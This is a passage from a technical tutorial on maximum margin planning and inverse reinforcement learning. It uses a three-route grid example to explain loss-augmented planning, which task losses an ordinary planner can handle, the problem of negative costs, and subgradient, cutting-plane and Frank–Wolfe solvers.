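We start with w = (1, 2), so a road cell costs 1 and a grass cell costs 2. Subtracting the loss field leaves the cells on E unchanged, but lowers the cost of every other road cell to 0 and every other grass cell to 1. A shares its one road cell with E, so its augmented cost is 1 + 3 × 1 = 4. C shares two road cells with E, so its augmented cost is 2 × 1 + 6 × 0 = 2. The planner gets these totals by adding up cell costs as usual, without separate information about the loss of a whole route.

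| Route | Task loss | Cost at w = (1, 2) | Augmented cost | Cost at w = (3, 6) | Augmented cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (demonstrated) | 0 | **6** | 6 | **18** | 18 |
| A | 3 | 7 | 4 | 21 | 18 |
| C | 6 | 8 | **2** | 24 | 18 |

At w = (1, 2), ordinary planning already returns E, but the loss-augmented planner returns C. E's cost is 1 lower than A's when it should be 3 lower, and 2 lower than C's when it should be 6 lower. The hinge is the largest shortfall, 6 − 2 = 4.

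Tripling both weights doesn't change the planner's choices, but it triples the differences in cost between the routes. At w = (3, 6), A's cost is 3 more than E's, and C's is 6 more. All three augmented costs are 18, so every requirement holds with equality and the hinge is zero.

No shorter weight vector can do this. With road cost r and grass cost g, the requirements for A and C are

2g − 3r ≥ 3 and 4r − g ≥ 6

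Adding twice the second requirement to the first gives 5r ≥ 15, so r must be at least 3. The first requirement then means g must be at least 6. The demonstration alone allowed any grass-to-road ratio between 1.5 and 4, and the margin requirements with this loss give a ratio of 2. A different loss could give a different ratio.

The example also shows why training uses the hinge instead of the task loss. With the road cost fixed at 1, the loss of the planner's route is 3 when g is below 1.5, 0 when g is between 1.5 and 4, and 6 when g is above 4. The loss is flat apart from these two jumps, so a small change in g usually doesn't show which way to move. With the same road cost, the hinge is the larger of 6 − 2g and g + 2, which slopes everywhere.

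But the hinge's minimum can also be in the wrong place. On this line, it is at g = 4/3, where A costs 5 and E costs 5.33, so the planner takes the wrong route. Because the road cost is fixed at 1, the weights stay too small to provide margins of 3 and 6, and the minimum is a compromise between the two shortfalls.

A high λ has a similar effect. With λ = 1, the weights that minimise R are about (0.62, 0.45), and the planner again returns A. It returns E only once λ is below about 0.31, and the weights reach (3, 6) once λ is below about 0.098. Too much regularisation can therefore prevent the method from reproducing its only demonstration, even when perfect weights exist.

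### Why training makes bad paths cheaper

Loss augmentation teaches a planner to avoid bad routes by lowering the cost of those routes, which may seem odd. At w = (1, 2), the planner takes route C on the augmented map, the route least like the expert's. In their 2006 plots of new terrain, Ratliff and colleagues likewise found that the loss-augmented paths were generally worse than those planned with the learned costs alone.

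Subtracting each alternative path's loss from its cost during training makes it harder for the demonstrated path to have the lowest cost. If it still does, then its real cost must be lower than each alternative's by at least that alternative's loss. After training, the robot plans with the real costs, w·F.

Finding the worst violation also shows which costs need to change. The planner returns C on the augmented map at w = (1, 2), so the weight update raises C's cost relative to E's. If training used ordinary planning, the planner would return E, leaving no gap between the two paths, and learning would stop with E's cost only 1 below A's. A small error in the costs could then make the planner choose A.

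The handicap also rules out the useless all-zero weights, which would otherwise have a hinge of zero. At w = 0, the augmented map is just the negative loss field, so the planner finds the path with the highest loss. In the example, that path is C, which gives a hinge of 6.

Subtracting the loss can push the cost of a step below zero, which Dijkstra and A* can't handle. With these planners, the loss therefore has to be small enough that no step has a negative cost.

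### How it differs from feature matching

Two years earlier, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had also combined a planner with a margin. They assume that the expert is trying to minimise an unknown cost that is linear in the features, though not necessarily succeeding. Their learner doesn't have to find the expert's weights. It looks for a policy whose expected feature totals Φ are within a small distance ε of the expert's totals Φ_E. (They give later steps less weight in these totals.) For any weights of length at most 1,

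|w·Φ − w·Φ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖Φ − Φ_E‖ ≤ ε

so the learner's policy costs at most ε more than the expert's, whatever the expert's true weights are.

To find such a policy, the algorithm keeps a list of the policies it has tried. In each round, it looks for weights of length at most 1 under which the expert scores better than every policy on the list by the largest possible margin, t. It then plans with these weights and adds the resulting policy to the list. The algorithm stops when t falls to ε or below. The margin therefore measures how much the learner still has to improve, whereas in maximum margin planning the finished weights should give the expert a margin over the alternatives.

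The margin t is also the same for every policy on the list, however different that policy is from the demonstration. In the three-route example (without discounting), once the list contains A and C, t is largest when the road and grass weights are in the ratio 3:7. At w = (3, 7), E costs 19 and both A and C cost 24. Maximum margin planning instead gives grass twice the weight of road, which puts C's cost twice as far above E's as A's is. The planner chooses E with either set of weights here, but its choices could differ on another map.

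In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues criticise feature matching as both too strict and too loose. They call it too strict because real experts don't act inside the planner's simplified model and are rarely optimal even in their own terms, so there is almost never a single optimal policy with the demonstrated feature totals. They call it too loose because infinitely many mixtures of policies do have those totals, and these mixtures can behave very differently. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces a list of policies, which a designer can inspect to pick one. Otherwise, the program chooses one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the expert's.

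Suppose the expert's route has four road cells and four grass cells, and the only other routes have eight road cells or eight grass cells. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between these two alternatives matches the expert's average totals exactly but never takes the expert's route. Maximum margin planning doesn't solve this case either. The cost of the expert's route is always the average of the other two costs, so it can't be lower than both, and the hinge can't fall below the average of the alternatives' losses. But the designer can at least tell from the large hinge that the features are inadequate.

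Maximum margin planning needs no assumption about what the expert is trying to minimise. Ratliff and colleagues compare it to discriminative learning, which only predicts the output, and they compare feature matching to generative learning, which models how the data was produced.

The weaker assumption also gives a weaker guarantee. If the expert has a linear cost, feature matching guarantees a policy that is nearly as good as the expert's under that cost, and Abbeel and Ng show that this guarantee degrades gradually when the true cost is only approximately linear. The bound on the hinge limits only the task loss, which the designer chose. A route that the expert would have liked just as much still counts as an error if it passes through different cells. Which guarantee is more useful depends on whether the designer trusts the assumption about the expert more than the choice of loss.

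The methods also differ in the demonstrations they are designed to use. Abbeel and Ng work with one decision process, in which the expert may give many demonstrations. In one of their experiments, the world is a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 blocks, and each feature indicates whether the robot is in a particular block. The resulting weights measure how desirable each block of that grid is, so they are no use on a different map. Their method also accepts features with a more general meaning, such as which lane a car is in. Maximum margin planning adds up hinge losses from many maps, each with its own start and goal, to fit one set of weights to all of them.

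Learning costs is especially convenient when destinations vary. As *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* points out, a table of costs needs one entry for each state-action pair, whatever the destination. A table that stores a policy directly needs a separate set of entries for every destination, because the best turn at a junction depends on where the traveller is going. With learned costs, a navigation service can compute the cost of every road segment once, store the results and answer each new request with a fast graph search.

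## Which losses can an ordinary planner handle?

A planner can find the worst margin violation in a single call if the loss is a sum over the steps of the path, give or take a constant:

L(μ) = k + l·μ, for every valid μ

Here l is the loss field and k is a constant that is the same for every path. The designer subtracts l from the cost map, runs the planner, and then subtracts k from the total to get the right hinge. Subtracting k doesn't affect which path the planner chooses, because it lowers every path's total equally.

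### Two ways to count wrong cells

The one-sided Hamming loss, which is 3 for A and 6 for C in the three-route example, meets this condition with k = 0.

That count ignores the cells of E that a route fails to visit, which the full Hamming loss includes. A enters three cells off E and misses four of E's five, so its loss is 7. C enters six and misses three, so its loss is 9. A planner only adds up costs for cells that a path enters, so there is no obvious place to charge for the cells it skips. The solution is to charge for all five cells of E in advance, and refund 1 each time the path enters one of them:

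L(μ) = 5 + (cells off E) − (cells on E)

This gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 for A, 5 + 6 − 2 = 9 for C, and 5 + 0 − 5 = 0 for E. The constant k is 5, and the field is +1 off E and −1 on E. Subtracting the field lowers the cost of each cell off E by 1 and raises the cost of each cell on E by 1.

Both formulas assume that a path enters each cell at most once. If it enters an off-route cell twice, l·μ goes up by 2 although only one cell is wrong, and if it enters a cell of E twice, it collects the refund twice. Crusher's planner breaks the assumption differently, because its paths can cut across the corner of a cell. As Ratliff and colleagues explain in *Learning to Search*, an entry of μ is then the distance travelled inside that cell, up to √2 cell widths. The one-sided loss still works as a measure of the distance travelled off the route, but the refund no longer matches the number of missed cells.

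The entries of the field can take values other than 0 and 1. They can rise gradually with distance from the demonstrated path, or be especially high for steps the designer knows are bad.

When moves can fail, l·μ is an expected loss, and value iteration solves the augmented problem by repeatedly setting

V(s) = min over a of [w·f(s, a) − l(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The only change from ordinary planning is the term −l(s, a). But the designer has to choose the field with some care. Suppose a step along the expert's route has a 20 per cent chance of sliding the robot into a ditch, and the ditch has a loss of 1. Even the expert's own policy then has an expected loss of 0.2, and no weights can bring the slack below that. Ratliff and colleagues suggest, as one option, penalising actions that differ from the expert's in the states the expert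 reaches. The expert's policy then has no loss, however unlucky the robot is.

The full Hamming loss is harder to extend to policies because the refund relies on each entry of μ_E being 0 or 1. If the expert's policy reaches a cell half the time, the mismatch |μ − 0.5| has a kink at 0.5, so no single number for that cell can reproduce it.

### Losses that depend on the whole path

A loss is not a sum over steps if swapping everything after a shared cell changes the total loss of two paths. The two new paths together use the same steps as the old ones, so the swap cannot change the total of an additive loss.

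Suppose the expert's route has two legs of two cells each, and each leg has one alternative. The first leg's alternative has two cells, one of them off the expert's route. The second leg's alternative has six cells, five of them off the expert's route.

| First leg | Second leg | Cells off the route | Full Hamming loss | Cells off the route, divided by path length | 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
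| expert's | expert's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alternative | alternative | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| alternative | expert's | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| expert's | alternative | 5 | 6 | 0.625 | 1 |

Swapping the second legs turns the first two rows into the last two. The swap leaves the total at 6 for the one-sided loss and at 8 for the full Hamming loss. The total rises from 0.75 to 0.875 for the loss divided by path length, and from 1 to 2 for the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for any path other than the expert's. Because these last two totals change, neither loss can come from a loss field.

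For outdoor navigation, Ratliff and colleagues' *Learning to Search* gives a loss in the divided form, which averages a penalty over the cells of the planned path. The penalty rises from 0 on the demonstrated path towards 1 far from it. But the paper's training algorithm subtracts a fixed field, which can't depend on the length of a path that the planner hasn't found yet. The average may therefore have served only to score finished routes.

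A planner would have to fix the path length first to handle the division exactly. Among paths of exactly n steps, the divisor is constant, so the planner can subtract l/n from the cost of each step. It then has to count steps and repeat the search for every n up to the longest path allowed. Dividing by the length of the demonstrated path is much simpler because that length is known in advance. In the three-route example, this division turns the losses of 3 and 6 into 0.6 and 1.2.

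The 0/1 loss requires the same margin of 1 over every alternative. The planner first runs on the ordinary costs. If it returns a path other than the demonstrated one, the returned path is the worst violation. Otherwise, the second-cheapest path is. Any other simple path skips at least one demonstrated step, so we can find the second-cheapest by blocking the demonstrated steps one at a time, replanning after each, and keeping the cheapest result. For route E, this takes five more calls. On a map without loops, one call is enough if the planner also records whether the path has left E yet. One advantage of the 0/1 loss is that we subtract it from the total only once, after planning, so it never makes a cell's cost negative.

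Slack rescaling can't fold the loss into the step costs either, so the search has to find the cheapest path or label for each value of the loss and compare them. Bauer, Görnitz and colleagues, in *Efficient Algorithms for Exact Inference in Sequence Labeling SVMs*, find all of these at once for sequences such as words. They add the number of errors so far to the state of the Viterbi algorithm. In terms of costs, let D(t, j, k) be the lowest cost of labelling the first t positions with label j in the last of them and exactly k errors in total. Then

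D(t, j, k) = min over i of [D(t − 1, i, k′) + g(i, j)]

where g(i, j) is the cost of putting label j after label i at position t. The earlier count k′ is k − 1 if j is wrong and k if it is right. At the end of the sequence, the program combines each final D with its error count and picks the worst violation.

The method works for any function of the Hamming loss, including its square and the 0/1 loss, with either kind of rescaling. With T positions and N labels, it takes on the order of T²N² operations, compared with TN² for the ordinary Viterbi algorithm. In Bauer and colleagues' timings, one search over a sequence of 2,000 positions took about a minute, while the ordinary algorithm with margin rescaling took less than 0.2 seconds. They conclude that training on sequences this long is practical only with a few hundred examples or fewer.

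Slack rescaling's extra work gained little accuracy in Bauer and colleagues' experiments. They simulated gene finding with sequences of 100 positions and two labels, and trained on 500 examples at six levels of noise. Slack rescaling was no more accurate than margin rescaling at the three lowest levels, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points more accurate at the three highest. Bauer and colleagues call the difference insignificant. The data were synthetic, so slack rescaling might matter more on real problems, but these results give a designer little reason to use it.

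A route planner could use the same idea by making each state a pair of the current cell and the number of off-route cells so far. On a 50-by-50 grid with up to 100 off-route cells, this increases the number of states from 2,500 to 252,500. Unlike a word, which always moves on to the next position, a route can also revisit cells, so the optimal way to reach a count of 60 may be to drive in circles.

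None of these restrictions applies when there are few enough alternatives to list. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to choose its next foothold from 961 candidates. A program can compute the cost and loss of each candidate separately, so the loss can take any form.

### When subtracting the loss makes a cost negative

Even with an additive loss, Dijkstra's algorithm and A* need nonnegative costs. In the three-route example, the one-sided loss subtracts 1 from the cost of each cell outside E, so a road cell there has a negative cost whenever the road weight r is below 1. Negative costs are hard to avoid during training, since the 2006 algorithm starts with all the weights at zero, where every off-route cell would have an augmented cost of −1. Costs can also be negative at the end of training. With λ = 1, the best weights were about (0.62, 0.45),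 which gives off-route road cells a cost of −0.38 and off-route grass cells a cost of −0.55.

Dijkstra's algorithm finalises places in order of their cost from the start, which assumes that a path never gets cheaper as it gets longer. Suppose the goal is one step away at a cost of 2, and a detour reaches it in two steps that cost 3 and −2. The detour costs 1 in total, but the algorithm finalises the goal at 2 before it explores the detour's second step. A* also relies on an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high, and with negative costs ahead, even an estimate of zero can be too high.

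Loops cause a more serious problem. If two neighbouring off-route road cells cost −0.38 each, a path can go back and forth between them and lower its total by 0.76 each round trip. No plan is then cheapest, and the hinge is infinite. The compact version of the training program, which has an unknown v(s) for each state, automatically rules out weights that produce such loops. If we add up its inequalities around a loop, the v terms cancel, so the loop's total augmented cost can't be negative.

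A planner can handle individual negative costs if no loop has a negative total. In that case, the Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the lowest-cost path by repeatedly checking every step on the map, and it also detects negative loops. On a 50-by-50 grid with eight moves per cell, this could take about 48 million checks, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm checks each of the roughly 19,400 steps once.

We could instead forbid the path from visiting any state twice, but this makes the search NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. For example, if the weights are zero and the demonstrated path is a single step from start to goal, the augmented problem is to find the simple path that enters the most other cells. Solving it would reveal whether any path from start to goal visits every cell exactly once, which is the NP-complete Hamiltonian path problem.

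### Which remedies work?

One option is to repair the cost map after subtracting the loss. Mandi, Höller and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning*, faced the same difficulty when they trained a model to predict action costs from information such as weather forecasts. Their loss is regret, the true cost of a plan minus the true cost of the best plan, so it is a sum over actions minus a constant. During training, their planner has to use twice the predicted cost minus the true cost for each action, which is negative whenever the predicted cost is less than half the true cost.

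They try two repairs for negative costs. The first sets them to zero, which loses the order among them. The second adds the same amount to every action's cost, just enough to raise the lowest to zero. This keeps the order of the actions but can change the order of the plans, because the amount is added more times in a plan with more actions. The table shows both repairs applied to the three-route example at w = (0.2, 0.4), where the lowest augmented cost of any cell is −0.8.

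| Route | Augmented cost | With negative costs set to 0 | With 0.8 added to each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (demonstrated) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| A | −1.6 | **0.2** | **1.6** |
| C | **−4.4** | 0.4 | 2.0 |

C has the largest violation, but the planner returns A with either repair, which can send training in the wrong direction. C has more road than E, so comparing E with C would raise the cost of road and move it out of the range where the planner makes this mistake. A has less road than E, so comparing E with A lowers the cost of road even further.

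Adding a constant is harmless when all the alternatives have the same number of steps, as the spellings of a word do. Mandi and colleagues also add a penalty to the training objective for each negative cost, so the model learns to avoid them. Their approach consistently produced better plans than training a model only to predict the costs accurately. Inexact repairs therefore don't necessarily prevent useful learning.

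Another apparent remedy is to use a smaller loss. If each off-route cell had a loss of 0.1, its cost could fall to 0.1 before the augmented cost became negative. But the learned weights shrink as well. Suppose we multiply the loss by κ and write the weights as w = κu. The training objective becomes

κ × [hinge(u) + (λκ/2)‖u‖²]

where the hinge inside the brackets uses the original loss. The solution is therefore κ times the one we would get with the original loss and a regularisation constant of λκ. The augmented costs shrink by the same factor, so their signs don't change. Any benefit comes from the weaker regularisation, which the designer could get by lowering λ directly. A smaller loss does help, however, if the program already enforces a fixed minimum cost, because it can bring the largest loss below that minimum.

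With a fixed horizon, the planner can find the lowest-cost path even when some costs are negative. It copies the map once for each time step, and every move leads to the next copy, so the enlarged graph has no loops. For a 50-by-50 grid and 100 time steps, it checks about 2 million moves. The path can still revisit a cell, however, and with negative costs it will often circle until the time runs out. The hinge loss still bounds the task loss if the horizon is long enough for the route the planner would return, but the bound can be very loose because training then has to rule out circling plans that the robot would never follow.

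If the original map has no loops, none of this is necessary. When a robot can move only east or south, for instance, the planner can process the cells in order and find the lowest-cost path in one pass, even with negative costs. Most outdoor maps can't be restricted like this without excluding good routes. Some planners for road vehicles avoid loops by choosing from a discrete set of trajectories. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) treats the task loss as one more component of a trajectory's cost. Its training procedure keeps the learned weights positive, but comparing a finite set of trajectories would work with negative totals too.

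For ordinary maps with loops, the best remedy is to constrain the weights. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues proposed either keeping every weight non-negative when the features are non-negative or requiring a positive cost for each state-action pair. Their paper *Learning to Search* requires every cost in the training maps to exceed a fixed positive constant. Silver and colleagues similarly correct the weights whenever some terrain has a cost of zero or less. These rules apply before the loss is subtracted, so they guarantee non-negative augmented costs only if the minimum cost is at least as high as the largest entry in the loss field. For an A* planner that needs positive costs, the minimum must be strictly higher.

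Later versions of the method learn the logarithm of the cost. Exponentiating it always gives a positive cost, but the cost can still be smaller than the loss. In the version in *Learning to Search*, every cell starts with a cost of 1. Subtracting a loss of 1 from an off-route cell leaves zero, so its augmented cost becomes negative as soon as training lowers its original cost. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes maximum margin planning as Dijkstra's algorithm on costs that already include the margin. For that search to be exact, the combined cost of each road segment can't be negative.

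With the Hamming field, the designer therefore needs every off-route cell to have a cost of at least 1. A cell whose features are all zero has zero cost under any weights, so meeting this minimum may require a constant feature, which adds the same amount to the cost of every cell. The constraint can change the solution when regularisation is strong. In the three-route example with λ = 1, it moves the best weights from (0.62, 0.45) to (1, 1.33), and the planner still returns A instead of E. When λ is below about 0.41, the best weights satisfy the constraint without it being imposed. The planner returns E only when λ is below about 0.31, so in this example the constraint never rules out a solution that reproduces the demonstration.

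## How are the cost weights computed?

The training objective has exactly one minimum whenever λ is positive, so every sound solver reaches the same weights. Solvers differ in how they handle the planning problem inside the objective. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues gave both a compact program and a subgradient method. The compact program has an unknown v(s) for each state, and a general quadratic solver can solve it without a planner. The subgradient method repeatedly plans and adjusts the weights. Cutting planes, the working-list method that Tsochantaridis and colleagues used for structured SVMs, also applies to paths.

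### Planning as a set of inequalities

The quadratic program works because planning is itself a linear program. Its unknowns are the visitation counts μ, which can't be negative, and its constraints are the conservation law. For every state s except the goal,

Σ μ(s, a) − Σ p(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) = 1 if s is the start, and 0 otherwise

The first sum runs over the actions a and gives the flow out of s. The second runs over all state-action pairs (s′, a′) and gives the flow into s. The planner must find the counts μ with the lowest augmented cost c̃·μ.

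Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with one unknown for each constraint. Here that means one number v(s) for each state. The dual makes v(start) as large as possible, subject to v(goal) = 0 and

v(s) ≤ c̃(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′), for every s and a

To see how the two programs are related, multiply each of these inequalities by μ(s, a) and add them all up. The cost terms add up to c̃·μ. Because flow is conserved, the v terms cancel everywhere except at the start, which leaves

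v(start) ≤ c̃·μ

Any v that satisfies the inequalities therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan. By strong duality, the highest of these bounds equals the cost of the cheapest plan. The best v(s) is the augmented cost still to come from s, which value iteration also computes.

We can now replace the minimum over μ in the margin requirement with a maximum over v:

w·Fμ_E ≤ max over v of v(start) + ξ

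This helps because a number is no greater than a maximum as soon as it is no greater than one of the candidates. The training program doesn't have to find the best v, only one that is good enough, so v can simply join the list of unknowns:

minimise (1/N) Σ ξᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖², subject to, for every map i,

w·Fᵢμᵢ ≤ vᵢ(start) + ξᵢ

vᵢ(s) ≤ w·fᵢ(s, a) − lᵢ(s, a) + Σ pᵢ(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′), for every s and a

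with vᵢ(goal) = 0. Oh, in *Robot Learning*, works through the same derivation line by line, but in rewards, so the inequalities point the other way. In the three-route example at w = (1, 2), the largest possible v(start) is 2, the augmented cost of C, which gives the same hinge of 4 as before.

Visitation counts correspond to the marginals in the max-margin Markov network. Taskar and colleagues also wrote out the companion program, which has an extra unknown for each rule that makes the marginals agree. These unknowns correspond to the values v(s), and they act like the messages the Viterbi algorithm passes along a word, which record the lowest cost so far for each letter.

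The main drawback of both programs is their size. With 100 training maps of 50 by 50 cells, the planning program has 250,000 values and about 1.9 million inequalities. The quadratic term in Taskar and colleagues' dual grows with the square of the number of words and links, and was often too large for standard solvers. Taskar and colleagues instead used sequential minimal optimisation, which picks two spellings of a training word and uses a formula to shift weight from one to the other. Running the Viterbi algorithm shows whether further shifts would help. In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues criticised this method as slow to converge in both theory and practice.

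"Maximum Margin Planning" argues against the quadratic program because solving it is at least as hard as solving the planning problem for a single map as a linear program. Specialised planners such as A* usually solve that problem much faster than a general solver can.

### The subgradient method

The hinge is the height of the highest of many planes, so it has kinks where planes cross, and it has no gradient there. A subgradient is a substitute that exists everywhere. At weights w, it is any vector q for which

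hinge(w′) ≥ hinge(w) + q·(w′ − w), for every w′

In other words, a plane with slope q that touches the hinge at w never rises above it. The planner supplies such a plane. If μ* is the path it returns on the augmented map, then that path's plane is the highest one at w, and it can't be above the hinge anywhere else. Its slope is therefore a subgradient:

q = Fμ_E − Fμ*

This is just the difference between two lists of feature totals. Moving the weights against q raises the cost of features that the planner's path has too much of, and lowers the cost of features it has too little of. The full algorithm is:

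1. Start with w = 0, or with any other allowed weights.
2. For each map i, compute the costs w·Fᵢ, subtract the loss field lᵢ and plan. Call the resulting path or policy μᵢ*.
3. Compute q = λw + (1/N) Σ (Fᵢμᵢ − Fᵢμᵢ*).
4. Replace w with w − ηq, where η is a step size chosen in advance.
5. If the new weights break a constraint, project them back onto the allowed set.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

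When the objective uses squared hinges, as in the 2006 experiments, step 3 also multiplies each map's difference by twice its hinge and divides it by the squared length of the demonstrated path. Maps with large violations then have more influence on the update.

Step 5 keeps the costs positive for planners such as A*. If the constraint is that no weight may be negative, the projection sets negative weights to zero. If every state-action pair must cost at least m, Ratliff and colleagues suggest repeatedly correcting the most violated constraint. For a pair with features f, the smallest correction replaces w with

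w + (m − w·f) f / ‖f‖²

For instance, a cell that is half road and half grass has features (0.5, 0.5). At w = (0.6, 1), it costs 0.8. If the minimum is 1, the correction adds 0.2 to both weights. A series of such corrections may not end at the nearest allowed weights, but the convergence results only require that the projection never moves w further from any allowed weights, and each correction meets that condition.

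### Two steps on the three routes

In the three-route example, the augmented planner returns C at w = (1, 2). C's feature totals are (8, 0), and E's are (4, 1). With a step size of 0.1 and without the λw term, the update adds a tenth of the difference, (0.4, −0.1), which gives w = (1.4, 1.9). At these weights, the augmented planner returns A, whose totals are (1, 3), so the next update adds (−0.3, 0.2) and gives w = (1.1, 2.1).

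| Weights (road, grass) | Shortfall of A's margin | Shortfall of C's margin | Hinge | Route on ordinary costs | Distance from (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 4 | E | 4.47 |
| (1.4, 1.9) | 3.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | A | 4.40 |
| (1.1, 2.1) | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | E | 4.34 |

The first step lowers the hinge but makes the planner wrongly choose A, which now costs 7.1, over E, which costs 7.5. The second step restores the right plan but raises the hinge. Ratliff and colleagues note that the objective often increases like this, so the subgradient method is not strictly a descent method.

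The hinge rises because the second step is based only on A. The step reduces A's shortfall by 1.3 but increases C's by 1.4, and the hinge is the larger of the two shortfalls. A step size below about 0.08 would have lowered the hinge here. But where the two shortfalls are equal, even the smallest step raises the hinge, because the update for either one increases the other's shortfall.

Ratliff and colleagues warned in 2007 that line search, which moves along each update to the point with the lowest objective, can leave the algorithm stuck at the wrong weights. In the example, a line search on the second step would stop at about (1.28, 1.98), where both shortfalls are 2.87. Neither update can lower the hinge from there, so every later search would choose a step of zero, even though the hinge is zero at (3, 6).

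With fixed steps, progress shows up in the distance to the solution w* instead. Multiplying out the update and applying the definition of a subgradient gives

‖w_new − w*‖² ≤ ‖w − w*‖² − 2η[hinge(w) − hinge(w*)] + η²‖q‖²

If η is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one, and the weights move closer to w*. In the example, the squared distance to (3, 6) falls from 20 to 19.37 and then to 18.82.

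The 2007 version of the algorithm returns the weights with the lowest objective value it has found. Of the three weight vectors in the table, it would return (1.4, 1.9), the only one that gives the wrong route.

### How fast does it converge?

The 2006 convergence result for constant steps requires a step size η of at most 1/λ, and a limit G on the length of the subgradients near the solution. After t steps,

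‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ηG²/λ

The first term shrinks by a constant factor at every step, which is called linear convergence. The second term doesn't shrink, so the result only guarantees that the weights come within about √(ηG²/λ) of the solution.

That distance can be large. In the three-route example with λ = 0.09, the solution is (3, 6) and G is about 5. A step size of 0.1 guarantees only that the final distance is at most 5.3, hardly better than the 6.7 between the solution and the zero vector. To guarantee a distance of 0.5, the step size must be 0.0009, and the first term then takes about 8,600 steps to halve. These figures show the trade-off between speed and precision, but they are worst cases, and real runs may do much better.

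Shrinking steps avoid the trade-off in principle. If step t has size r/t for some constant r, the weights converge to the exact minimum, but at a slower than linear rate. Another common step size is a constant divided by the square root of t. Ratliff and colleagues used this rule in their handwriting experiment and updated the weights after every word instead of after a full pass. Training and testing on all ten folds took 17 seconds in total.

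### Cutting planes

The cutting-plane algorithm of Tsochantaridis and colleagues keeps the paths that the subgradient method discards after a single update. It starts with an empty list of margin requirements and, for each training map, calls the augmented planner to find the worst violation. If that violation exceeds the map's current slack by more than a tolerance ε, the algorithm adds the requirement to its list. A quadratic solver then finds the best weights for the requirements on the list. Once a full pass over the maps adds nothing, all the requirements hold to within ε, including those never added to the list.

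In the three-route example, suppose λ = 0.09 and every cell must cost at least 1. With an empty list, the best weights are (1, 1). The augmented planner returns A, and solving with A's requirement gives (1, 3). The planner then returns C, and solving with both requirements gives (3, 6). A third call finds no violation, so the algorithm stops at the exact solution.

Tsochantaridis and colleagues proved a limit on the length of the list. Let L_max be the largest possible task loss, and let D be the greatest length of any feature difference Fμ − Fμ_E. With margin rescaling, the algorithm adds at most

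max(2N L_max / ε, 8 L_max D² / (λε²))

requirements. The proof uses the fact that each addition raises the minimum of the current program by at least a certain amount. That minimum can never exceed the objective at w = 0, so the additions have to end.

The number of possible paths doesn't appear in this limit, but *Accelerated Training of Max-Margin Markov Networks with Kernels* calls this kind of independence somewhat misleading because D depends on the set of labels. On maps, feature totals grow with distance, so paths ten times as long can make D² a hundred times as large. The dependence on ε is less of a concern because a later analysis of a closely related algorithm improved it from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

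Some textbooks present maximum margin planning as a method that keeps a growing list of policies. In their 2026 textbook, Gammelli and colleagues start from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which compares the expert with every policy found so far. They replace its uniform margin with one that grows with the difference between the policies, and add a slack variable. The resulting method is close to cutting planes, but it finds the next policy as Abbeel and Ng do, by planning on the learned costs without subtracting the loss.

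That difference can change the final weights. In the example above, ordinary planning at (1, 1) also returns A, so the next weights are again (1, 3). But at (1, 3) the ordinary planner returns E, the demonstrated route, so there is no new alternative to add and the weights stay the same. C then costs only 1 more than E, but the required margin is 6.

### What does one iteration cost?

| Method | Planner calls per iteration | Other work per iteration | What it stores |
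|---|---|---|---|
| Compact quadratic program | none | a general solver's step on all states of all maps together | every value and inequality |
| Subgradient | one per map | one small adjustment to each weight | the weights |
| Cutting planes | one per map | up to one quadratic program per map, over the list so far | the weights and the list |

For the 100 maps above, one subgradient iteration runs Dijkstra's algorithm 100 times and checks about 1.9 million moves. The compact program has one inequality for each of those moves, so an iteration takes roughly as much work as reading through it once. A general solver does far more work at every step. The compact program is a reasonable choice for a few small maps, because it needs no step size and can include minimum costs as additional inequalities.

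Cutting planes make better use of each planner call, but they require solving quadratic programs. These are usually small, because each listed path is represented only by its feature difference and its loss, however many cells it crosses. The extra work is worthwhile if planning is slow and there are only a few dozen features.

Several other solvers for structured SVMs need more than an ordinary planner. Exponentiated-gradient methods need averages over all possible labels. The method of Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan, in *Structured Prediction, Dual Extragradient and Bregman Projections*, updates the weights and the marginals (or flows) together, and has to project the marginals or flows back onto the valid set after each update. Dynamic programming or a network-flow algorithm can do this projection, but Dijkstra's algorithm and A* can't.

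### Newer solvers

The subgradient method's main practical problems are choosing the step sizes and knowing when to stop. Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues (2012), in *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs*, addressed both by working on the dual, which is a smooth quadratic with no kinks. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm minimises a smooth function over a bounded region by repeatedly finding the best corner of the region for the current slope, and moving part of the way there. For a structured SVM, a corner is a choice of one label for each training example, and loss-augmented inference finds the best one. In terms of the weights, the update is

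w ← (1 − θ)w + θw_s, where w_s = (1/λN) Σ (Fᵢμᵢ* − Fᵢμᵢ)

The subgradient in step 3 of the earlier algorithm equals λ(w − w_s), so this update is a subgradient step of size θ/λ. But a formula gives the best θ each time, and this line search can't get stuck because the dual has no kinks. The same calculation gives the duality gap, an upper limit on how far the objective is above its minimum, so the designer can stop when the gap is small enough. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues also showed that a common form of the cutting-plane algorithm is a variant of Frank–Wolfe that finds the same corners but then re-optimises over all the corners found so far.

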